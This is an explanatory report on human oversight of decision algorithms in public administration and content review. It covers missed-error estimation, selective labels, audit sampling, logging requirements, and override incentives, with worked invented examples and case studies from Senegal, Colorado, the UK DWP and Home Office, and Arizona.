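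Suppose reviewers at the invented organisation leave 17 of every 100 assigned cases undone, or about 20 of the day's 120. The effect depends on why they skip them. If they skip cases at random, they see about 30 harmful cases instead of 36 and catch 27 instead of 32. If they can tell which cases are harmless and skip only those, they still catch 32. A manager who looked only at the completion rate could not tell whether reviewers were ignoring good advice or correcting bad advice.

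### An algorithm that valued property better than officials

Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied a property census in the Dakar region between 2021 and 2023. The tax administration needed to estimate each property's annual rental value to tax it. The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one, officials valued properties using their own judgement. In the other, an algorithm calculated the values from satellite images and details that officials recorded on site.

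Knebelmann and colleagues also calculated values for the second group with a simpler algorithm that used only each property's location and built area and needed no input from officials. Certified property assessors valued 2,289 of the properties to provide a benchmark for accuracy. The table shows how much each method reduced the average error compared with officials' judgement, and the tax rate it implied for the most valuable fifth of properties. Under the tax code, that rate should have been 8.6%.

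| Method | Reduction in error | Tax rate on the most valuable fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | – | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with details from officials | 45% | 5.2% |
| Algorithm without details from officials | 56% | 6.6% |

Officials undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones. As a result, owners of the least valuable fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 3.8%, more than twice the rate for the most valuable fifth. Estimates also varied greatly from one official to another.

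Corruption does not seem to have been the main reason officials undervalued expensive properties. They undervalued them in the same way when Knebelmann and colleagues had them value properties from photographs in a test where they had nothing to gain. They also gave the same property a 31% lower value when the description listed its owner as retired. More training or experience would not have improved their estimates much.

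Officials no longer chose the final value, but they recorded some details wrongly, which made the algorithm less accurate than it was without their details. However, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the least valuable fifth of properties. If the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing the owners of these properties, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend leaving them to officials and using the simpler algorithm for the rest.

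The researchers calibrated both algorithms on 4,916 valuations by professional assessors and then judged them against assessors' values, which could give the algorithms an unfair advantage over officials. The algorithms still did better than officials on properties left out of the calibration. Versions based on values from a separate survey were less accurate, but they also outperformed officials.

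### Four differences between the settings

The table compares the Colorado trial with the two Senegalese experiments on four points that could explain the different results.

| | Colorado referrals | Senegalese audits | Senegalese property values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew that the algorithm did not | The current allegation | Informal knowledge about firms | Little, except about cheap properties |
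| Who had to act on the selection | Investigators, after a team had chosen the family | Inspectors, including on firms the algorithm had chosen | Nobody had to select a case, because the census valued every property |
| Data | Long records of past cases and whether each child entered foster care | Incomplete outside records and no measure of true evasion | Thousands of professional valuations |
| Role of the algorithm | Advised the team | Replaced inspectors' choice | Replaced officials' estimate |
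| Best result | Team with the score | Inspectors | Algorithm without officials' details |

The settings differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. The comparison can still suggest where an agency should expect problems.

People's extra knowledge is useful only if they can act on it. A Colorado team heard the allegation before looking at the score and could take both into account. In Senegal, inspectors selected firms for half of the programme and could use their knowledge of those firms. The algorithm selected firms for the other half, and someone who doubted that one of them was worth auditing could do little except not carry out the audit. The property officials were as free to use what they knew as the inspectors who chose audits, but they knew too little about property prices for it to help.

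The need for staff cooperation also differed. An algorithm can value a property without convincing anyone that the value is right, but an audit takes an inspector's time and effort. An agency that lets an algorithm select cases should therefore record how many of them staff complete and why they skip the rest. The Colorado trial avoided much of the problem of skipped cases because a team of social workers had agreed on every family that an investigator visited.

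Data quality affects what an algorithm can learn. Knebelmann and colleagues note that the audit researchers could not observe evasion in advance, so their formula resembled a standard checklist of risks, while the property algorithm could learn from professional valuations. The Colorado data fell in between. The developers knew which of about 500,000 past referrals had led to foster care, but that outcome depends partly on the agency's own decisions and is only a rough guide to maltreatment. If one child later entered foster care and another did not, the score ranked the first child higher about 76% of the time. This was accurate enough to inform a discussion, but people still had many mistakes to correct.

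The property experiment also shows that an algorithm can do well when it replaces people's judgement. An agency deciding whether an algorithm should advise its staff or replace their judgement could start by checking how accurate they are on cases where it can find out the correct answer. In Dakar, the assessors' valuations made this check possible. The correct answer is much harder to establish in child protection and tax audits, so an agency that removed people from the decision might not notice if its choices got worse.

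## How do errors pass from one stage to the next, and how can they be found?

An organisation stops a harmful case only if the classifier flags it, a reviewer gets to it and the reviewer recognises it as harmful. In the invented organisation, the classifier flags 80% of harmful cases and reviewers recognise 90% of those they see. If reviewers had time to review every flagged case, the organisation would stop 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of harmful cases, or 36 of the day's 50.

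The reviewers have time for only 120 of the 135 flags. If they leave out 15 at random, each flagged case has an 89% chance of a review, and the organisation stops 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.9 = 64% of the harmful cases, or 32. If they instead rush through all 135 and recognise only 80% of the harmful ones, the organisation again stops 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A manager who knew only the final figure could not tell whether the organisation was missing flagged cases because nobody reviewed them or because reviewers failed to recognise them as harmful.

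### Why each rate depends on the stage before

In general,

P(stopped | harmful) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(reviewed | harmful, flagged) × P(recognised | harmful, flagged, reviewed).

The bar means "given that", so each rate counts only the harmful cases that got through the previous stage. It is easy to use the wrong rate. Suppose reviewers skip the 15 flags with the lowest scores, and only 2 of those cases are harmful. They have reviewed 89% of all flags but 95% of the harmful ones (38 of 40), and the organisation stops 68% of harmful cases instead of 64%. The effect depends on which cases people skip, as with the audits that Senegal's tax inspectors left undone.

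The share of harmful cases that reviewers recognise also depends on which cases the classifier passes to them. Suppose 25 of the 50 harmful cases are plain and 25 are disguised, and the classifier flags all the plain ones but only 15 of the disguised ones. Reviewers have time to check every flag, and they recognise 90% of harmful cases in a test with equal numbers of each kind. The number they stop depends on how their mistakes are split between plain and disguised cases.

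| Reviewers' weakness | Plain cases recognised | Disguised cases recognised | Harmful cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 90% | 90% | 36 |
| Disguised cases, like the classifier | 100% | 80% | 37 |
| Plain cases, unlike the classifier | 80% | 100% | 35 |

The organisation stops slightly more harmful cases when the reviewers and the classifier have the same weakness. The reviewers can only reject flags, so a harmful case is stopped only if the classifier flags it and a reviewer upholds the flag. Fewer harmful cases are missed when both tend to fail on the same ones. Different mistakes were an advantage in the earlier example of the doctor and the algorithm because the doctor could correct the algorithm in both directions.

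A weakness that reviewers share with the classifier matters more when the organisation looks for harmful cases the classifier missed. These reviewers recognise 37 of the 40 harmful cases they normally see (92.5%), but would recognise only 8 of the 10 unflagged ones (80%), all of which are disguised.

### Why false alarms are visible and misses are not

With 120 reviews a day, the invented organisation misses 18 harmful cases. They are spread over three groups.

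| Group | Cases a day | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Flagged but not reviewed | 15 | 4.4 | 30% |
| Reviewed and wrongly or rightly cleared | 88 | 3.6 | 4% |

None of the 18 appears in the organisation's records as a mistake. Nobody looked at the cases in the first two groups, and the harmful cases in the third look the same on file as the harmless ones. An analyst who assumed the 32 confirmed cases were the only harmful ones would conclude that the classifier had a sensitivity of 100%.

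False alarms are much easier to notice than missed fraud, since a fraudster whose claim went through has no reason to report the mistake. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and if the reviewer wrongly upholds it, the person affected may complain.

This imbalance can lead managers to make the system worse. Suppose they raise the threshold, and flags fall from 135 to 80, of which 32 are harmful. Precision rises from 30% to 40%, and the backlog disappears. But the classifier now misses 18 harmful cases a day instead of 10. Reviewers see 32 harmful cases instead of 36 and catch about 29, three fewer than before. Every figure the managers can see improves except the number of confirmed cases, and they could take that fall to mean that less harm was occurring.

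Some misses are found later through evidence from outside the process, such as the interval cancers in the Swedish screening trial and the hospital records in the Colorado trial.

### Learning only from the cases someone chose

Selective labels are a more general form of this problem. A label is the known outcome of a case, such as "harmful", and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes become known. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that would confirm whether they are ill.

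*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the standard example of bail decisions. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge releases 60 and detains 40 who seemed evasive at the hearing. Six of the 60 fail to return, so an algorithm that uses only the paperwork estimates a 10% absence rate for all 100. If 12 of the detained defendants would also have failed to return, a court that released everyone on the algorithm's advice would expect 10 absences but have 18.

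Analysts often try to correct for this by giving extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. This works only if the records include every relevant factor that influenced the choice, and here they don't, because nobody recorded who seemed evasive. Every kind of case must also have had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this second assumption is rarely reasonable. If judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, the data contain no outcomes for that kind, so there are no labelled cases to weight.

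When these assumptions fail, researchers may have to report a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for some measures of error, and gives single estimates only under assumptions much like the two above.

Another option is to use experts' decisions as substitute labels where the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests this in simulations modelled partly on child protection, where an agency sees the outcome only if it accepts a referral. Hiding the other outcomes during training made every method less accurate except one that only predicted the human decision. The method that combined expert decisions with outcomes did best, except in a situation where it was already known to fail. However, experts may agree because they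 all make the same mistake, which the algorithm would then learn.

### How retraining can make a blind spot worse

Selective labels do more damage when an organisation keeps retraining a classifier on the cases that the classifier itself selected. The loop has four steps:

1. The classifier scores every case and flags those above the threshold.
2. Reviewers decide the flagged cases, and the organisation saves their decisions as labels.
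3. The organisation trains a new classifier on those labels. It may also count the unflagged cases as harmless, since nobody found anything wrong with them.
4. The new classifier gives lower scores to the kinds of case that produced few confirmed finds, so fewer of them get a flag next time.

Suppose 100 messages of a new kind arrive each month, and 20 of them are scams. The classifier can't tell which, so a fifth of those it flags are scams. Suppose also that reviewers make no mistakes and that the organisation counts every unflagged message as harmless. The number flagged each month is invented, but it falls because each new classifier learns a lower scam rate than the last.

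| Month | Messages flagged | Scams found | Scam rate the next classifier learns | Precision | Share of scams caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1% | 20% | 5% |

Precision stays at 20% throughout, so a manager who monitored only precision would not notice that the share of scams caught had fallen from 50% to 5%.

Leaving unflagged messages out of the training data would stop this decline, because the classifier would learn the correct rate of 20% from the flagged ones. But it would not help with a kind of message that the classifier never flags, since the organisation would have no labels to correct the mistake. If the classifier flagged only the most suspicious messages of a kind, the next version could also learn too high a rate for the rest.

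To break the loop, the organisation has to review some cases that the classifier would not have selected. OLBACID's label-gathering queue does this for kinds of post whose average harm is still unclear. Drawing cases at random is simpler and also produces an estimate of how many harmful cases the classifier misses.

### Auditing the unflagged cases

An audit sample is a set of cases, flagged or not, drawn at random for checking. Suppose the invented organisation checks 20 of its 865 unflagged cases every day. Ten of the 865 are harmful, so the sample contains 20 × 10/865 = 0.23 harmful cases a day on average, or about one every four days.

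The audit checks use a sixth of the reviewers' capacity. If they replace reviews of flagged cases, reviewers see 100 flags a day instead of 120 and catch about 27 harmful cases instead of 32. The audit directly recovers almost none of that loss, so it is worthwhile only if the organisation uses the results to improve the classifier, the threshold or the staffing. The organisation could reduce the loss by auditing for only part of the year.

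Each sampled case represents 865/20 = 43.25 unflagged cases, so each harmful case the auditors find adds 43.25 to the estimated number of misses. If they find 5 in 20 working days, the estimate is 5 × 43.25 ≈ 216 misses, or 10.8 a day. If each day's flags include 40 harmful cases, the classifier's estimated miss rate is 10.8/(40 + 10.8) ≈ 21%, close to the true 20%. In practice, the 40 is also an estimate, because reviewers don't check every flag and misjudge some of the ones they do check.

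Five finds are too few for a precise estimate. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the 20-day audit and for an audit lasting a working year.

| Length of audit | Cases checked | Harmful cases found | Estimated misses a day | 95% interval | Implied sensitivity of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 400 | 5 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 25 | 62% to 92% |
| 250 days | 5,000 | 58 | 10.0 | 7.6 to 13 | 75% to 84% |

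After a month, the organisation would not know whether its classifier was excellent or mediocre. A short audit that finds nothing is even less informative, because a week's sample of 100 checks has a 31% chance of containing no harmful cases.

Auditors' mistakes also matter more than usual because harmful cases are so rare. If auditors wrongly call 1% of harmless cases harmful, 400 checks produce about 4 false finds, nearly as many as the true ones, and the estimated number of misses almost doubles. Having a second person confirm each find would take little time because there are so few. Auditors can also overlook harmful cases, especially if they share the classifier's weakness, and only a more careful check of the cases they cleared would reveal these errors.

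The organisation can get more from the same 20 checks by using the scores to choose which cases to check. Suppose the 165 unflagged cases closest to the threshold include 7 of the harmful ones, and the other 700 include 3. If auditors check 10 from each group, they can expect to find a harmful case about every two days instead of every four. The estimate would also be about as precise as one from 27 checks drawn from all the unflagged cases.

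The misses found now need different weights, because cases near the threshold were much more likely to be selected for checking. Each miss found near the threshold counts as 165/10 = 16.5 misses, and each one found among the rest counts as 700/10 = 70. If 20 days of checks find 8 misses near the threshold and 1 among the rest, the estimate is (8 × 16.5 + 1 × 70)/20 = 10.1 misses a day. Counting them without weights would exaggerate the share of misses that lie near the threshold.

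Checking only the cases near the threshold would be a mistake, even though it would find the most errors. The classifier is most confidently wrong about the 3 harmful cases with low scores, and retraining would never correct such errors if nobody checked low-scoring cases.

Auditors should also recheck some of the cases that reviewers cleared. About 4% of those are harmful, so rechecking them would find three or four times as many misses as checking the same number of randomly chosen unflagged cases. These misses are the reviewers' mistakes, so the organisation should count them separately from the classifier's.

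The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random samples on a much larger scale. It checks a sample of benefit claims and applies the error rates it finds to total spending (DWP, *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*). This sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

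### The records an auditor needs

An audit can find a missed case, but working out where the mistake happened requires good records. Suppose three harmful messages got through when the threshold was 0.70. The first scored 0.68 and was never flagged. The second scored 0.74 but was 130th in the queue, and reviewers stopped at 120. A reviewer opened the third and cleared it after 20 seconds. With records of each message's score, queue position and review time, the organisation might change the threshold in response to the first miss, the queue in response to the second, and the pace of work in response to the third.

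| Record | How an auditor can use it |
|---|---|
| Score | See how close the case came to a flag, and weight audit finds correctly |
| Model version | Check whether misses began after an update |
| Threshold at the time | Confirm whether the case should have had a flag |
| Queue position | Tell whether the case was too far back for anyone to reach it |
| Assignee | See whether misses are concentrated among certain reviewers |
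| Time spent | Compare mistakes in quick and slow reviews |
| Decision | Separate cases that reviewers cleared from those they never decided |
| Reason | Tell whether the reviewer overlooked the evidence or misjudged it |

The organisation also needs the first three for unflagged cases, along with each case's chance of entering the audit sample. It should save them when the classifier runs, because a later version may give the same case a different score.

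Software can automatically record everything in the table except the reason, which takes review time to write. If each reason takes 15 seconds, writing them for 120 reviews a day takes half an hour, enough for six more cases at five minutes each. An organisation short of time could ask for reasons only in a random selection of cases, plus any with serious consequences.

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

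This duty does not yet apply. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a law in June 2026 that delayed the high-risk rules, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

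Article 12 also leaves much of the detail open. It sets a minimum list of records only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article describes the purposes of the log but does not mention thresholds, queue positions or reviewers' reasons. Much of that information comes from the queue software, so an organisation could have a complete log of its classifier and still be unable to explain why nobody reviewed a case.

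### A British trial that outsiders can only partly check

In 2026 DWP was testing a machine learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff review. Universal Credit is the UK's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still make every decision about a claim, and that DWP keeps some selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

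The model is part of a programme called Targeted Case Review, which began in 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP had been choosing claims for it with simple rules, and some at random. The random selections are meant to reveal new types of error. A claimant usually has two weeks to send evidence and then has a telephone interview. DWP can suspend payments to claimants who miss the deadline.

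Outsiders can check how often these reviews found something wrong before the trial. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600, or 21%, found an incorrect claim, including cases where the claimant was getting too little. The annual rate fell from 32% to 24% and then to 20% as the programme grew. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the British anti-poverty charity CPAG, reports that DWP had expected a steady rate of around 30%.

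In 2024–25 the programme's 20% was also lower than the 24% that DWP found in the random sample for its annual statistics. If the two figures were comparable, they would mean that selecting claims by rules worked worse than selecting them at random, but DWP told the National Audit Office that they are hard to compare, because the annual sample counts any error of at least 10 pence, while the reviews are meant to find larger ones. DWP already selects some reviews at random, and it could largely settle the question by publishing their results separately, so that outsiders could compare both methods under the same definition of an error.

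The number of errors the new model misses is harder to find out. An outsider could estimate its sensitivity from three figures:

sensitivity = share of claims selected × precision / share of all claims with errors.

For the invented organisation, this gives 0.135 × 0.296/0.05 = 80%. Suppose DWP's model selected 10% of claims and 36% of those had errors, compared with 24% of all claims. The model would look much better than the old rules but find only 0.10 × 0.36/0.24 = 15% of the incorrect claims. IBTimes UK's account gives neither the share selected nor the precision.

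Outsiders can learn much more when a department publishes its tests, as an older DWP model shows. Since May 2022, that model has flagged possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new Universal Credit claimants. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It does not pay a flagged request until a caseworker has reviewed it.

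The National Audit Office describes several safeguards against these problems. Caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, without seeing the risk scores or knowing whether the model sent them a given request. This prevents the scores from influencing the decisions that DWP uses to improve the model. DWP also compared the model with the control group and found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying the risk of fraud.

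DWP also tested whether the model treated groups of claimants fairly by comparing how often it flagged people in each group with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud. People aged 45 and over and people who were not UK nationals were flagged more often than the confirmed fraud justified. Legitimate claimants who were flagged typically faced a day's delay and had to find more evidence.

DWP could run this test on only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questionnaire. The test also relies on confirmed fraud among flagged requests, so DWP can use it to detect when the model flags a group too often, but not to measure how much fraud the model misses in each group. The control group could help measure the missed fraud if it were large enough.

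DWP did not publish an earlier analysis from 2024, saying that publication would make the model less effective against fraud. In its annual report, it said only that the results raised no immediate concerns. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis showing statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Disparities alone do not prove unfair treatment, since fraud rates may differ between groups, but outsiders could not examine this with only the department's summary.

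Researchers without access to a model can still study its effects on people. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws partly on interviews with 22 claimants who had gone through a Targeted Case Review. Such interviews can reveal burdens that error rates don't measure, but 22 people are too few to estimate how often the selection goes wrong, and the sample would not include claimants whose errors DWP never noticed.

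DWP has a reason to keep its criteria secret, because a fraudster who knew them could avoid a review. That reason is much weaker for overall error rates. A fraudster would gain little from knowing that the model selected 10% of claims and that 36% of those contained errors, but outsiders could combine those figures with the results of a random sample to estimate how much the model misses.

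## What allows a person to overrule the algorithm?

In most of the systems described so far, staff may override the algorithm, meaning they may reject its advice. Overrides can correct the algorithm's mistakes, but permission to override is of little use if staff have no practical way to act on it.

British border officers had trouble getting watchlist mistakes corrected after October 2024, when the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, replaced the system behind the lists. A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time, but in the new one, Helios, only the owner of the original data could change a record. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* that staff had no dedicated way to report a mistake. They also had instructions to leave personal information out of their reports,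 so they could hardly tell the owner whose record was wrong.

In the first ten days, staff sent the old team 87 requests for corrections, which it could no longer make. Meanwhile, incorrect records led officers to hold some travellers for unnecessary checks. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and about 5,000 incorrect records had been removed.

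*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for a person to oversee an algorithm effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, she must be able to change the outcome, know enough to judge when to change it, be in a fit state to act on that judgement and want to prevent harm. When she is working through a queue of cases, whether she meets these conditions depends on details that a manager can check.

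| What the reviewer needs | Permission on paper | Ability in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She may examine any case fully | Her daily target leaves her enough minutes |
| Independent information | She may consider other evidence | She can open the original records as well as the score |
| Authority | She makes the final decision | Her decision takes effect, or a supervisor is free to approve it |
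| Equal effort | She can accept or reject the advice | Rejecting it takes about as many steps as accepting it |
| No penalty | Policy encourages professional judgement | Her manager does not punish a reasoned override that turns out badly |

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County provides some of the best evidence that staff can correct an algorithm. The county began showing risk scores to its child protection call workers in August 2016. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated scores from incomplete family histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most pairs were the same or close, but some were far apart.

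Workers sent investigators to 66% of the referrals labelled "mandatory screen-in", even though rejecting that label required a supervisor's approval. Among referrals that had the label only because of the fault, the share was 57%. The gap between correctly and wrongly labelled referrals is wider than 9 percentage points, because the 66% includes the wrongly labelled ones.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals that showed a score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and 15% of the rest. Referrals that should have had the mandatory label went to investigators about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when the foster care score was more than 12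 points too low.

When scores were too high, workers showed a similarly clear pattern only in the highest band. The 57% is well above the county's overall investigation rate of about 45%, so the wrong label may still have influenced some decisions.

Workers could correct scores because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the right information. They also had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. But the kind of fault may matter more than that experience, because the zeros contradicted records that workers could read. If a family's history had been missing from the records too, workers would have had only the call to go on.

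The study was retrospective and measured decisions against a correctly calculated score, which can still be wrong about a child. The results of the visits suggest that many of the corrections were sensible, but nobody knows what visits to the other families would have found.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

In other settings, overrides have often done harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews experiments in which people rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. It also cites studies of American courts that use risk scores to inform decisions about pretrial detention. Judges often overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, which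 found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may understand the risk but give weight to something the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the charge. Such factors would not by themselves explain a racial gap among people with the same score. A judge may also expect more blame for a crime by someone released than for a needless detention.

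The same person can make both useful and harmful overrides. In the earlier example, the doctor and the algorithm disagree in 29 of 100 cases, and the algorithm is right in 17 of those. Suppose that in 10 of the 29 the doctor knows a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, such as the result of an old scan, and that the algorithm is wrong in 8 of those 10. In the other 19 she just has a different impression, and the algorithm is wrong in only 4.

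| When the doctor overrides | Overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 85 |
| Only when she knows a relevant fact | 10 | 91 |
| Whenever she disagrees | 29 | 80 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an override is worthwhile when the algorithm is more likely to be wrong than right. Otherwise, the reviewer should override if

p > Hₒ / (Hₒ + H_f),

where p is the probability that the algorithm is wrong, Hₒ is the harm from a mistaken override and H_f is the harm from following mistaken advice. In the invented organisation, clearing a flag by mistake leaves a harmful case in place, while upholding one by mistake leads to action against a harmless case. If the first mistake is 12 times as bad as the second, a reviewer should clear a flag only when she is more than 12/13, or about 92%, sure that it is wrong.

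The same formula shows the effect of a penalty. Suppose the two mistakes are equally harmful, but a manager blames staff three times as much for a mistaken override as for following mistaken advice. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will override only when she is more than 75% sure the advice is wrong, so she will follow advice that she thinks has a 70% chance of being wrong.

An organisation can therefore learn little about whether staff are exercising good judgement by counting overrides. Green notes that guidance from European and British data protection bodies treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation could satisfy such a rule by making staff disagree more, but the doctor would become less accurate once she had to override the algorithm without a good reason. The organisation would learn more by checking a random sample of both overrides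 and agreements against the best available evidence of the truth.

### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

A person should find it easier to disagree with an algorithm if she sees its output only after giving her own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's and could change their own.

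The rows on right and wrong AI answers cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.

| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
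| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The difference in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference in overall accuracy was too small for a study of this size to confirm. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, but marking every finding absent would have scored about 93%, so precision, the share of findings marked present that were actually there, is more informative. Precision was 42% when radiologists saw the AI's output first, 39% when they answered first, and 52% for the AI alone.

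Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer formed their initial judgments independently, but they almost never changed them afterward. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed, and 65 of the 70 revisions were to the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues think that reopening a finished case takes extra mental effort. These radiologists also felt that the AI slowed them down.

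When radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start marked a finding that it had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. A colleague who had not committed to an answer might be more willing to reconsider the finding than the first radiologist.

Recording an answer first did not take extra time here, although it did in the later experiment with invented medicine, where people worked against a clock. The radiologists' average times ranged from about one minute per image to more than six, so 19 people were too few to rule out a moderate delay. They also had only one image per animal and no clinical notes, and no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

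### The Home Office tool and the effort of disagreeing

The Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to the Home Office's description, quoted in an ICO decision, the program applies rules to immigration records and recommends the next action for officials to consider. The aim is to let staff spend more time on casework and less on finding the next record.

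The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. Training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and applications by EU citizens to stay in the UK. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

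This supports the claim that disagreeing takes more work, although the account does not give the length or form of the explanation. It also gives no figures for how often officials reject recommendations, so it is evidence that they have an incentive to accept them without much thought, but not that they do so. Computer Weekly reports that the group sent the ICO a 94-page legal complaint about IPIC and another tool in August 2025.

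The Home Office has since defended its use of AI in general. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report, quotes the department's position that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum cases. This leaves open whether those specialists have the time and freedom to disagree with the AI.

Requiring even a short explanation can affect both how many cases reviewers finish and how they decide them. Reviewers at the invented organisation clear 88 of the 120 flagged cases they see each day. If they had to spend one minute explaining each clearance but did not have to explain upholding a flag, they would have time for only about 105 reviews a day. A hurried reviewer who was unsure about a case could save a minute by upholding the flag. A 44-second note on every case would take about the same total time without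 making either decision quicker than the other.

Requiring extra effort to override can still be useful if it discourages the overrides that lower accuracy. In the doctor's case, having to name a specific fact might stop the 19 overrides based only on an impression and leave the other 10, which would raise her accuracy from 80% to 91%. Stopping all 29 would raise it only to 85%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for written reasons only when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI on a critical finding. An organisation that adopts such a rule needs to check which overrides it prevents.

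### Health insurance denials in Arizona

The extra effort can also depend on how the decision would affect the person, regardless of what the algorithm recommended. Arizona has taken this approach with health insurers, which can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary.

Suppose an insurer's software sorts 1,000 claims. It pays 900 immediately and sends 100 to a doctor with a recommendation to deny them. This sorting is already a decision, because it determines which claims are paid without question and which may be denied. If the doctor has four hours for the 100 claims, she can spend an average of 2.4 minutes on each. But if the system lets her approve denials in batches of 50, she can finish in two clicks without opening a file, and the insurer's records would still show that a doctor had made every denial.

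The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, appears to rule out those two clicks. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same applies when the insurer directly refuses prior authorisation, the approval a doctor requests before a treatment.

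The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as one of the first in the United States to stop insurers using AI as the final decision-maker on such denials, but the law never mentions AI. An earlier Arizona House version would have banned the use of AI to deny claims that need medical judgement, and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny such a claim without reviewing it individually, but neither rule is in the final text.

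The final wording is broader in one respect, because it also covers recommendations from a simple checklist or a junior employee. But it sets no minimum review time, and the enacted text adds no penalty of its own. A medical director who looked at each file for ten seconds and then followed the software could claim not to have relied solely on it.

Records could help a regulator test that claim. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that, under another Arizona law, medical directors no longer have to sign written refusals of prior authorisation, but insurers must still keep internal records of who was responsible. Naming the person responsible makes them accountable, but the time spent on each file, as in the audit records described earlier, would be better evidence of a real review.

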